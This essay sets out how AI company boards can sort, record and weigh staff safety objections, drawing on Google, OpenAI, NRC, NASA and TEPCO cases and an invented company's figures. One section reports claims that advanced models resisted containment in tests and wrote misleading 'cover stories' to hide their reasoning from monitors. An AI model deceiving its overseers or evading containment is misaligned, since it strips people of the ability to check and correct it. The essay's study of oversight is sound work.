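In 2018 Google was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage to help select targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). The petitioners wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", which is a view about the company's purpose. The project also posed a possible hazard, since software that misread the footage could contribute to a strike on the wrong people. But most signatories would presumably have objected even if the software never made a mistake. They could not point to a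 broken commitment, because Google published its pledge not to develop AI for weapons only after the protest.

That pledge changed how later objections should be sorted. In a 2024 letter quoted by TIME, staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, wrote that involvement with the military went against Google's "stated AI Principles". Anyone with access to the contracts could have checked this claim. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge from its public website. In WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals*, a DeepMind employee traced the start of a union drive to that month. An employee who raised the same objection a month later could no longer say that the work broke the pledge, only that its purpose was wrong, even though the contracts were the same. When allegations of broken commitments fall, a board should therefore check whether the company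 is keeping more of its commitments or has just made fewer.

The disputes of 2026 began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful use". According to The Decoder, more than 100 Google AI employees asked their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to draw the same red lines as Anthropic, which were no surveillance of American citizens and no autonomous weapons without human oversight. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter with similar demands (Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026). In April about 600 Google employees urged their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, writing that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes" (SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter*, 2026). Google could measure the hazard from mistakes, but even systems that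 work perfectly could centralize power.

One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google was offering general-purpose models it had not specifically trained or evaluated for such uses, so it could not know how they would fail. Google could settle much of this concern by running those evaluations. The researcher thought current models were too slow and too large to run on a drone, and worried more that the contract would set a precedent for later models.

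Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, complained publicly that Google could not veto uses of its models and had agreed to modify safety filters at the government's request. A lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI also read the contract as obliging Google to remove safeguards that got in the government's way. Turner's objection belongs in a safety log even though he also opposed the deal on ethical grounds. He has since left, and in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* he writes that a framework he proposed to management went "unevaluated".

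Two resignations over military work are harder to classify. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". A committee could check part of her claim by finding out who discussed the contract and for how long. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), research engineer Sofia Liguori left DeepMind in October over its current military contracts, not fears of a future AI catastrophe. A company that counts only catastrophic risks as safety matters would classify her objection as ethical, although any harm from existing contracts would come sooner.

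A single document can also contain several kinds of objection. The DeepMind staff who sought a union wanted Google to restore its weapons pledge, but they also wanted independent ethics oversight, stronger whistleblower protection and a right to refuse work that violated their moral beliefs (Fortune, 2026; Gizmodo). A sorter should split such a list and ask the four questions about each item. A letter with 600 signatures should count as one document, with the number of signatures recorded beside it, so that it does not obscure five separate warnings about a test.

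### OpenAI's board crisis

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, they accused him of failing in his duty to be candid with them but published no example. Their statement named no hazard, but records of what he had told them could have done much to show whether the accusation was true.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. They wrote that the directors were not competent to oversee the company and had never provided written evidence for their allegations. The letter was about who should run the company, but if OpenAI had been reporting a simple count of staff objections, the count would have jumped that week, and a new director might have mistaken the increase for a sign of safety concerns.

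Safety came into the dispute later, when Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a 2024 podcast interview that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that the independent review had ruled out safety as the reason for the dismissal. Both accounts could be right, because directors who cannot rely on what an executive tells them about safety processes lose both their trust in that executive and their means of judging the risk. If the directors had recorded the claim about safety processes separately, with dates, a reviewer could have checked it without settling the rest of the dispute.

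### The Axios report of November 24, 2026

Mills relied on more than two dozen people, all unnamed, some of whom worked outside Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills does not say how many held each view or how many came from each company, and a director cannot ask any of them what they saw.

A director can still take the report apart and sort the main claims.

- The most advanced internal models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. This names a hazard, and the company's own test records would show whether it is true.
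- Some models hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This also names a hazard, and it makes the test records less trustworthy.
- Executives will choose profits over safety. Nobody can test a motive, but a committee can list every occasion on which safety staff asked for a delay and see what happened.
- Companies should stop training new models. This concerns what the companies should be for, and for many who say it, it also follows from the danger in the first two claims.

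OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, but slower releases would do little about a model that is already hard to contain inside the company. Anthropic's reply addresses the staff's fears more directly. Its spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

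Most of the cases get more than one yes.

| Objection | Hazard and a way to harm? | Broken rule or commitment? | Could evidence settle it? | About the company's purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven petition, 2018 | Partly | No | Very little of it | Yes |
| DeepMind staff letter, 2024 | Partly | Yes, the AI Principles | Yes, by reading the contracts | Yes |
| Google staff letter, April 2026 | Yes, mistakes in military use | Not the weapons pledge, which had gone | Partly, by testing | Yes |
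| OpenAI directors, November 2023 | Not in their statement | Yes, candour towards the board | Largely, from records | Not openly |
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | No | No | Partly; staff asked for evidence | Yes |
| Axios: models are hard to contain | Yes | Only if the safety framework promises containment | Yes, from test records | No |
| Axios: stop training | Yes | Possibly | Partly | Yes |

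### When a company calls an objection "strategy"

Companies can reasonably distinguish disagreement from failure, since somebody has to decide even when experts differ. In its 2026 policy, OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it was, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

Managers also weigh consequences that objectors do not face. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government cancelled the company's contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Google could reasonably want to avoid this, and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Some employees will present political objections as safety concerns, because safety concerns get more attention and sometimes more legal protection.

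Critics reply that "strategy" is a convenient label, because the decision to train a more dangerous model is strategic and also creates the risk. Under OpenAI's policy, the Compliance team and its experts may conclude that a safety concern raises "a business or policy decision" that the appropriate people have made or are making. That finding can be correct even if the danger is real, because it concerns who decided. The policy also asks the employee to judge whether the debate was meaningful, which is hard for someone who was not present for it.

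Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who thinks researchers still have no reliable way to align AI systems, wrote that companies keep building them anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote in support of the Pacing the Frontier petition that the speed of AI development "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Someone who read only the part about competition would classify both statements as disagreements about strategy. It would be more useful to ask Hadfield which safety measures he thinks labs are under pressure to skip or weaken.

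The companies treat speed as a safety matter. OpenAI slowed its Astra model in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, and that month Anthropic concluded that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Wright reports that after Anthropic's listing in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". An Anthropic employee who thinks the company is moving too fast can now say that it is breaking a public commitment.

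The critics are right about the "strategic" label, and the companies are right that somebody has to decide. Calling an objection strategic should change who answers it, but the company should always record it. A researcher's doubt about one test can go to the head of testing. An objection to training the next model at all needs an answer from the people who chose to train it, and the directors should see both.

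### Dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Some organisations avoid much of the sorting problem by recording objections without asking why people made them. Employees and contractors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, can file a "differing professional opinion" against a position that the agency has already adopted. A separate "non-concurrence" process covers documents still in draft. The objection can be technical, legal or about policy, so nobody has to dress up a policy disagreement as a safety concern to get a hearing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out the steps:

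1. The employee normally tries to settle the matter informally. If that fails, they file a form describing the position they oppose, their alternative, how much it matters for safety, and what could happen if the agency does nothing.
2. A programme manager checks within 10 business days that the objection is in scope. Personnel grievances, allegations of fraud and repeats without significant new information go elsewhere.
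3. A panel, normally of three, reviews the objection. The objector can suggest members, and nobody on the panel should have authority over the objector. The panel first writes a summary of the issues and asks the objector to agree to it.
4. A senior manager reads the panel's report, which is not binding, and sends the objector a decision with reasons.
5. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

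Under the directive, the panel should not consider the objector's "qualifications or possible motives" in its review. The objector must still carry out the final decision.

In one case, a reactor had lost one of its emergency diesel generators, which supply power if the grid fails. Its licence allowed it to run for up to 10 days without the generator, and the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the requests, and staff filed differing professional opinions against the approvals, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*. The staff identified a hazard and how it could cause harm, and engineers could calculate much of the added risk. The director of the office that regulates reactors made the final decision. This is a weakness of the process, because the person who rules on an objection normally heads the office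 whose position it challenges.

Fear of retaliation is another weakness. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of people who had filed formal objections. About three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work, and 25% thought they had missed a promotion. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. Few people file objections, so the survey probably covered a small group, and people can misjudge why they got a bad review. But the agency's inspector general substantiated several of the complaints.

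Most NRC staff seem unwilling to use the process. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% of respondents would raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear regulation, but the agency had similar worries. In January 2018 it circulated a 100-page internal study of reprisals by Renee Pedersen, who had run the dissent programmes for years (Lochbaum, 2018, in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*). Congress later required the NRC to report on what it had done about the recommendations. Even if the panel has to ignore motives, a manager can still resent the objector, whose name is usually on the form. Staff who want confidentiality can ask a manager to file for them, but the programme does not accept anonymous objections.

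Staff use the two processes about 10 times a year or fewer, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. The NRC's target for resolving a differing professional opinion used to be 135 business days, about six months, and it often took longer. In March 2026 it cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The agency also introduced a screening tool that ranks objections by their importance for safety, so that the important ones get more resources. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said it did not want to spend years on an issue "if it's not that important".

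The faster timetable would suit an AI company much better, since six months can cover several model releases. But when the NRC adopted it, the agency had tried it on only two non-concurrences, which took 7.5 business days on average, and had not tried it on a differing professional opinion. The screening also means that objections are again sorted at the start. The objector and the agency often disagree about how much an issue matters for safety, so a screener who shares the agency's view will tend to give the objection less attention.

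### NASA after Columbia

In January 2003, foam struck the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage, and managers dropped the request. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling that decision wrong but never sent it to the managers. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA's project rules now give anyone involved in a decision three options: agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint paper that sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position and their recommendations. The paper goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is told about it. The manager's decision goes on the project's record, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA. In an emergency, the two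 sides can present the case orally and write it up afterwards.

The joint paper helps separate safety objections from other disagreements without anyone judging motives. Once both sides have listed the facts they agree on, the remaining dispute is either about evidence that somebody could collect or about how much risk to accept. An AI company could ask for the same kind of paper when a researcher and a product manager disagree about whether a test was long enough.

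In 2006, NASA launched the shuttle *Discovery* despite a public disagreement of this kind. The agency's chief engineer and chief safety officer both voted against the launch because foam could still break off the fuel tank. They did not appeal, since the crew could wait on the International Space Station for rescue if the shuttle was damaged. The administrator, Michael Griffin, accepted the risk, and his decision and reasons were on the record for everyone to see. *Discovery* returned safely, but that does not prove the two objectors wrong, because a launch with a 1-in-100 chance of disaster will usually go well.

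Formal dissent works less well for junior staff, who must sign their names and agree on a paper with someone who may be far more senior. Rocha's unsent email suggests how hard that can be. Evidence of how often staff use the process is scarce. The law helps a little. In 2005 Congress told NASA to plan protections for employees who raise concerns about dangers to the public or about "factors that could threaten the success of a mission" (U.S. Code's *Whistleblower protection*). Under that wording, an engineer can report a problem without first establishing that it is a safety problem.

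Anthropic's staff feedback on its Risk Reports resembles a public consultation more than an appeal. The board receives the comments with the decision, usually too late to change it, but directors can at least read comments about strategy alongside comments about missing tests. If the company included a written answer to each serious objection, as the NRC does, directors could also see which objections management had no good reply to.

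### Safeguards for the sorting

Two people should sort each objection independently. One can come from the risk function and the other from outside the company, and neither should work for the product team. They should see the text without the author's name and answer the four questions before anyone in management replies. If either of them finds a hazard, the objection goes into the safety log.

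The committee should also check how often the two sorters agree, although with only a dozen objections a year it should read the figure with care. Suppose each sorter finds a hazard in 10 of 12 objections, and they give the same answer on 10 of the 12, or 83%. Two people who each said yes that often at random would agree about 72% of the time. The usual correction for chance gives a score of 0.4, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The committee learns more by reading the two objections on which the sorters differed. The sorters can also practise on a few years of old concerns to get a larger sample.

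The company should keep the original text alongside any label or summary. At Wells Fargo, the key number dropped out of a draft while managers were editing it. If the wording would identify the author, the outside sorter can prepare a reworded version for the directors and keep the original under seal.

The board should see how many objections were reclassified. Suppose staff marked 9 of the 12 objections as safety concerns. The sorters moved 3 of them to the list about the company's purpose, and found a hazard in one that its author had filed as a complaint about a manager. A board paper that reported "7 safety concerns" would be accurate but would hide all four changes. It should also give the original count and the number moved in each direction, and the directors should read the three objections removed from the log. If nearly every change over two years takes an objection out of the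 log, either staff are exaggerating or the sorters are too quick to classify safety objections as disagreements about strategy, and reading the originals should show which.

Staff should have the same protection from retaliation whatever kind of objection they raise. If only safety concerns are protected, people will describe every objection as a safety concern, and those who misjudge the category will be exposed to retaliation.

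Once a year, the committee should compare the objections left out of the safety log with the year's incidents. Suppose an employee complained in March that the company was releasing models too fast, the sorters filed the complaint as a disagreement about the company's purpose, and in August a model escaped from a test that the team had shortened to meet a release date. The committee would then know that the sorters had missed at least one warning, and could reread the other objections about speed.

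## Reading the indicators together

Nearly every measure of staff concern has a harmless explanation on its own. Reports can fall because a quarter was quiet, and people can leave because a competitor is hiring. Directors learn more from one paper showing all the measures for the same months. Most companies already hold the data, but in separate departments. EFCOG, an association of US energy contractors, ran a pilot in which an organisation presented its existing data to senior managers as measures of safety culture. The managers found no specific problem but became more aware of where to look for leading indicators.

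No frontier AI developer appears to have published such a paper. Of the 12 safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, OpenAI's and Anthropic's did best on reporting to senior management and the board. The reports described in those two frameworks mainly covered what models can do and how well the safeguards work.

### One quarter at an invented company

An invented AI company has 3,000 staff, including 120 safety staff, and plans to release a model in mid-November. On July 1 it moved the team that tests models into the product division. In October the board's safety committee receives the figures below. The last column gives the average of the four previous quarters or, for survey answers, the result six months earlier.

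| Measure | July to September | Usual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from all staff | 12 | 13 |
| Safety reports from safety staff | 1 | 4 |
| Median time to a first reply by a person | 2 days | 3 days |
| Median time to close a report | 19 days | 26 days |
| Safety concerns past their deadline | 3, the oldest 140 days old | 1 |
| Reporters checked for retaliation | 9 of 14, no cases confirmed | 12 of 13, no cases confirmed |
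| Safety staff who answered the survey | 78 of 120 (65%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |
| Seen-but-not-raised rate, safety staff | 14 of 78 (18%) | 6 of 96 (6%) |
| Safety staff asked to soften, delay or leave out a finding | 4 | 1 |
| "We have enough time for the tests we promised" | 44% of safety staff, 81% of executives | 63% and 83% |
| Safety staff who left the company | 7 | 4.5 |
| Safety staff who moved to other work | 5 | 1 |
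| Recorded dissent | 5 objections, 4 to the same decision | 3 |

The company-wide total is unremarkable, since 3,000 people would file about 12 reports a quarter at NAVEX's median rate. Safety reports fell from four to one. If four is normal, about 9% of quarters would have one or none by chance alone, and about a third of years would include at least one such quarter. Some staff may also have written objections instead of filing reports, since written objections rose from three to five. The two routes together produced six items, against the usual seven.

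Replies and closures got faster, but the closure time excludes the three overdue safety concerns because they are still open. A busy director could miss this and take the faster times as good news. Nobody confirmed any retaliation, but the company checked on only 9 of the 14 people who had reported in the past year. A real board might get no figure for these checks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight companies it assessed a score of 0 on monitoring retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation.

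The survey result is the most worrying part of the paper. The seen-but-not-raised rate tripled, and a change of reporting channel cannot explain that, because the question asks whether people told anyone with the power to act. However, fewer people replied this time. Allowing for everyone who did not answer, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 47% now and from 5% to 25% six months ago, and those ranges overlap. Still, at least 14 of the people who know the models best saw a possible cause of serious harm and told nobody who could act on it. The gap between executives and safety staff on testing time also grew, from 20 points to 37.

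Seven people left the company and five transferred, so 12 people, a tenth of the team, stopped doing safety work in three months. The company hired 12 others, so a paper that gave only headcount would show no change. At a normal turnover of 15% a year, seven or more exits would happen by chance in about one quarter out of six. The transfers are harder to attribute to chance, but the July reorganisation may explain them.

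Four of the five objections concern a decision to cut the final tests of the November model from six weeks to three. These four came from two teams, and both people who sorted them found that each described a hazard. This is the only line in the paper that directly identifies something the committee can examine before the release.

### Reports against silence

A director with time for only two of these figures should compare the number of reports with the rate at which staff see concerns but don't raise them. They should judge whether each figure is high or low against the same group's past, since nobody has a benchmark for safety staff.

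| | Few staff saw a problem and kept quiet | Many staff saw a problem and kept quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Few reports** | Reassuring. There are probably few problems. | Suppression. Staff see problems and do not report them. |
| **Many reports** | An open culture. Staff raise most of what they see. | Real trouble. There are more problems than staff are reporting, even though they report many. |

The invented company's safety staff belong in the top right. A company where staff report many concerns and rarely stay silent still has to fix the problems they report. Few reports and little silence are reassuring only if most staff answered the survey and would recognise a problem.

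The grid can mislead when it covers too large a group, as a Japanese nuclear operator's experience suggests. At the Tokyo Electric Power Company, an internal oversight office reports to the board every quarter. Its report for January to March 2020 is a rare published case of a board being warned that a low count was a bad sign. Staff at the Fukushima Daiichi plant filed only about 60 condition reports a month, which cover anything unsafe, however minor, while staff at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant filed about 300. Inspectors' observations had prompted 44 of the 162 reports from December to February, so staff were reporting even less on their own initiative than the total suggested. The office recommended training managers to use the reports.

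At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the plant with the high count, intruder detectors were failing, and staff relied on substitute measures for long periods. Japan's nuclear regulator later found that these measures had not worked at several locations since March 2020, the last month the oversight office's report covered, and that the security guards knew it. The regulator gave the failure its most severe rating, according to World Nuclear News' *Security lapses impact Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restart*.

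TEPCO's *Summary of the Improvement Action Report on Unauthorized ID Card Use* (2021) partly explains why security concerns did not reach the company's president. Some of the plant's guards had doubted the substitute measures since about the end of fiscal 2018, but the group in charge did not listen. In September 2020, an operator used a colleague's card to enter the main control room. Guards noticed that he did not match the photograph but let him through. Some contract guards said that TEPCO employees had complained about them in the past and that it was hard to speak up. Periodic reports to the president contained nothing that would have alerted him to either problem.

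After the incidents, TEPCO analysed its staff surveys and found that the plant's security division scored worse on "open atmosphere" than the security divisions at its other two plants. Part of that analysis used a special survey held after the incidents, so it is unclear how much a director could have seen earlier. Even so, a single grid for the whole plant would have put the guards in the row for many reports. An AI company should therefore fill in the grid separately for each group that is large enough, including contractors.

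TEPCO also tried combining its measures into single scores. Its score for "safety awareness" averaged figures such as how often leaders emailed staff and what share of their messages staff read. TEPCO concluded that averaging had improved individual results but not the headline scores, and decided to stop averaging from fiscal 2020. At the invented company, faster replies would have offset part of the rise in silence in an average.

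### Adding up the evidence

Directors can combine measures by asking how much likelier each result would be if the company had a serious hidden problem, meaning a fault that could cause grave harm and that the board does not know about. Suppose a director thought before opening the paper that the chance of such a problem was 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a survey result this bad is three times likelier if the problem exists, and a cluster of seven exits twice as likely:

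*odds afterwards = 1/9 × 3 × 2 = 6/9, which is a chance of 6 ÷ 15 = 40%*

The same sum is easier to follow with 200 imaginary companies, 20 with a hidden problem and 180 without.

1. The bad survey result appears at 12 of the 20 (60%) and 36 of the 180 (20%). Of the 48 companies with that result, 12 have the problem, or 25%.
2. The exit cluster then appears at a third of the 12, which is 4, and at a sixth of the 36, which is 6. Of these 10 companies, 4 have the problem, or 40%.

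These ratios are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI companies. Measuring them would require searching many companies for hidden problems, then comparing the earlier surveys and exits of companies that had problems with those of companies that did not. The exit ratio is consistent with a simple calculation for a small team. If one hidden problem in four doubled a team's turnover and the others had no effect on it, seven or more exits would be about twice as likely when a problem existed. With weaker ratios of 1.5 and 1.2, the chance of a hidden problem would rise only to 17%, and with stronger ones of 5 and 3 it would reach 63%. Two bad signs therefore justify a search but do not prove that a problem exists.

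Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two signs are independent once the director knows whether the problem exists. The July reorganisation makes that doubtful. Some staff may not have known whom to tell about a problem afterwards, and others may have left because they disliked their new manager. The survey result and the exits would then both look worse even if the models were fine. Suppose such upheavals cause the exit cluster to appear at 10, rather than 6, of the 36 companies with a bad survey result but no hidden problem. The chance of a hidden problem then falls from 40% to 4 in 14, or 29%, which is only slightly above the 25% from the survey alone.

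The dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026 may be an example of one cause affecting several indicators. If they made colleagues afraid to speak, as Korbak and colleagues told the Safety and Security Committee, one decision led to three exits and probably also to worse survey answers and fewer reports. A director who counted the exits, survey answers and reports as three independent warnings would overstate the evidence of a hidden fault in the models, though fear among safety staff is a serious finding in itself.

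Counting each measure as separate evidence becomes more misleading as the paper adds measures. Ten measures that each multiplied the odds of a problem by only 1.5 would take a director's estimate from 10% to more than 85%, even if the reorganisation had caused all ten. The committee can test for a common cause by checking whether the silence and the departures began before July 1, and whether other teams that moved that day have similar figures. It should also ask whether the reorganisation created the problem, since people who test models may well find it harder to object to a release once they work for the division that wants it.

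### Triggers for questions and interviews

A committee should decide in advance which results will make it act, because results are easier to explain away afterwards. These triggers would suit the invented company.

| Trigger | What the committee does | How often it would go off with nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or more safety staff leave in a quarter | Asks the outside exit interviewer for the reasons | About one quarter in six |
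| Safety staff file one report or none in a quarter | Asks whether staff are using another route | About one quarter in eleven |
| The seen-but-not-raised rate doubles | Sends an outside interviewer to 20 safety staff within two weeks | Unknown |
| Anyone says that a manager asked them to soften a finding | Offers that person an independent interview | Sometimes, because people can mistake ordinary editing for pressure |
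| Two teams object to the same decision | Reads the objections and hears both sides | Often, where staff argue freely |
| A grave concern passes its deadline | Hears from the person who owes the answer | Sometimes, because hard cases take time |

All six indicators gave a warning in the hypothetical quarter. The committee can look into most of them with one round of interviews, which should include some people whose teams did not move in July. If three interviewees separately describe the same fault, the director no longer needs the 40%, because the committee can examine the fault itself.

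NRC inspectors work in a similar way. When performance problems at a nuclear plant lead to a closer inspection, the inspectors watch people at work, read up to five years of earlier reviews of the plant's safety culture, and then judge what they find.

No single number should stop a launch by itself. Exits would reach a threshold of seven by chance at least once in about half of all years, delaying models for no reason. Automatic stops would also give managers a reason to postpone a resignation or reclassify a report, and some staff a reason to answer the survey more gloomily than they feel. The numbers would then be less useful even as a prompt for questions.

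Supporters of hard triggers reply that directors under commercial pressure will always find a harmless explanation, and there is some evidence for this. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that xAI's August 2025 framework used "may" in several places where the February version had used "would". OpenAI's executives put the release date first when two employees asked for closer monitoring.

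Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for keeping operations stopped until staff can raise concerns safely. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), staff's fear of raising concerns contributed to severe safety problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. By October 1996, technical faults had shut down all three of its reactors. That month, the NRC ordered the owner not to restart any of them until it had a plan for handling staff concerns without retaliation and an outside firm to oversee the plan. The firm, Little Harbor Consultants, interviewed staff in the summer of 1997 and in February 1998, and judged the plant against 12 attributes of a strong safety culture. Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, relied considerably on the firm's findings when he told the commissioners that staff could now raise concerns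 safely enough for a restart. The commissioners authorised the restart in June 1998.

The NRC's requirement was firm, but people had to judge whether the owner had met it. The agency also used more than one measure afterwards. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, noted that complaints to the regulator had dropped substantially, but he considered the drop alongside staff surveys, visits about every three weeks and two week-long evaluations. He also warned that a management reorganisation could put staff under more stress. The restart came 20 months after the order, partly because the owner also had technical faults to fix. A frontier AI developer might release several models in that time, so its board would resist such a stop much more strongly.

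A board can keep the useful part of a hard trigger by requiring a procedure when the trigger is met, without fixing the decision in advance. At the hypothetical company, the triggers would oblige the committee to read the interviewer's findings before it let the November release go ahead. Two weeks of interviews starting in October need not delay the model. If the findings were late, the release would wait for them, but the directors could still approve it once they had read them.

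### What the board needs besides numbers

The committee should receive a short list of themes with the figures. At the invented company these might be testing time, monitoring of the company's own AI agents, and confusion about who decides since July. It should also see the three gravest open concerns in the reporters' own words. These could read:

1. "We cut the final tests from six weeks to three. In spring the worst failure appeared in week five."
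2. "At weekends nobody reads the alerts about what our own agents are doing."
3. "The manager who decides whether my finding matters is the one whose launch it would delay."

A director can act on each of these concerns without being an engineer. The spring test log would show when the failure appeared, and a staff rota would confirm or refute the point about weekends. The last concern suggests that the reorganisation had effects beyond unsettling people. A summary such as "some staff raised questions about testing and governance" would have left out these details, as summaries did at Wells Fargo and Commonwealth Bank. Someone outside management should choose the three concerns, and the committee's chair should read the rest.

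For each overdue case, the board paper should name the executive who owes the answer, the original deadline and the reason for the delay. It should also include the questions behind any survey results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave the reviewers the questions from its internal survey and details of its follow-up with participants, and directors should get at least as much. The EU's code of practice asks companies to assign someone, such as the head of internal audit, to assure the board that the company's risk processes are adequate, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of companies. That person could check the board paper's figures against the original records.

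Outsiders may also ask whether a company was warned. In 2026 US Rep. Casar questioned Anthropic about security incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter, his office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned of such an incident. A board with a dated log of warnings could check the answer itself.

The committee should also meet the head of safety on a fixed date every quarter, without the chief executive or other managers. Useful questions include which decision the head of safety would have made differently and what was cut from the paper. But the head of safety may be too close to management or the person staff are complaining about, so the directors should sometimes meet a more junior member of the team as well.

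### Protecting the people behind the figures

Even a count of reports can reveal who filed one. If managers learn that safety staff filed one report between July and September, they may remember who was upset in August. Only the committee should see quarterly figures this small. Managers should get a 12-month total once a year, because if it were updated every quarter they could work out each new figure by subtraction.

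Quoting concerns in the reporters' own words carries more risk of identifying them. If only one person ran the spring tests, the remark about week five identifies its author. Whoever prepares the paper should ask the author, through the reporting channel, to approve the exact wording, and offer to paraphrase it. The quotations should go to directors in a separate annex that executives do not receive. The people who prepare the annex also need protection, since a manager may press them for a name. In the Future of Life Institute's analysis, none of the eight companies explicitly protected staff who receive or investigate reports.

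Contracts can protect an outside interviewer's independence. Little Harbor's contract barred it from working for Millstone's owner for 12 months after the order ended, so that it had no reason to write flattering reports to win more work. The owner later asked to lift the ban so that it could keep using the firm, and Travers did not object because the firm had been suitably critical. The exception was reasonable given the firm's record, but the clause offers little protection if a company expects to waive it every time.

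Managers should not earn bonuses for low numbers of reports, exits or objections. A manager can reduce all three by persuading people not to file, and the board would then see the figures improve while staff were telling it less. The NRC's proposed examples of good leadership include managers who reward people for raising issues. Bonuses for high numbers would also be a mistake, because they would fill the log with trivial reports. The invented company could instead judge its managers on whether they answered concerns on time, gave written reasons and made the fixes they had promised, with the outside reviewer checking a sample of the files.
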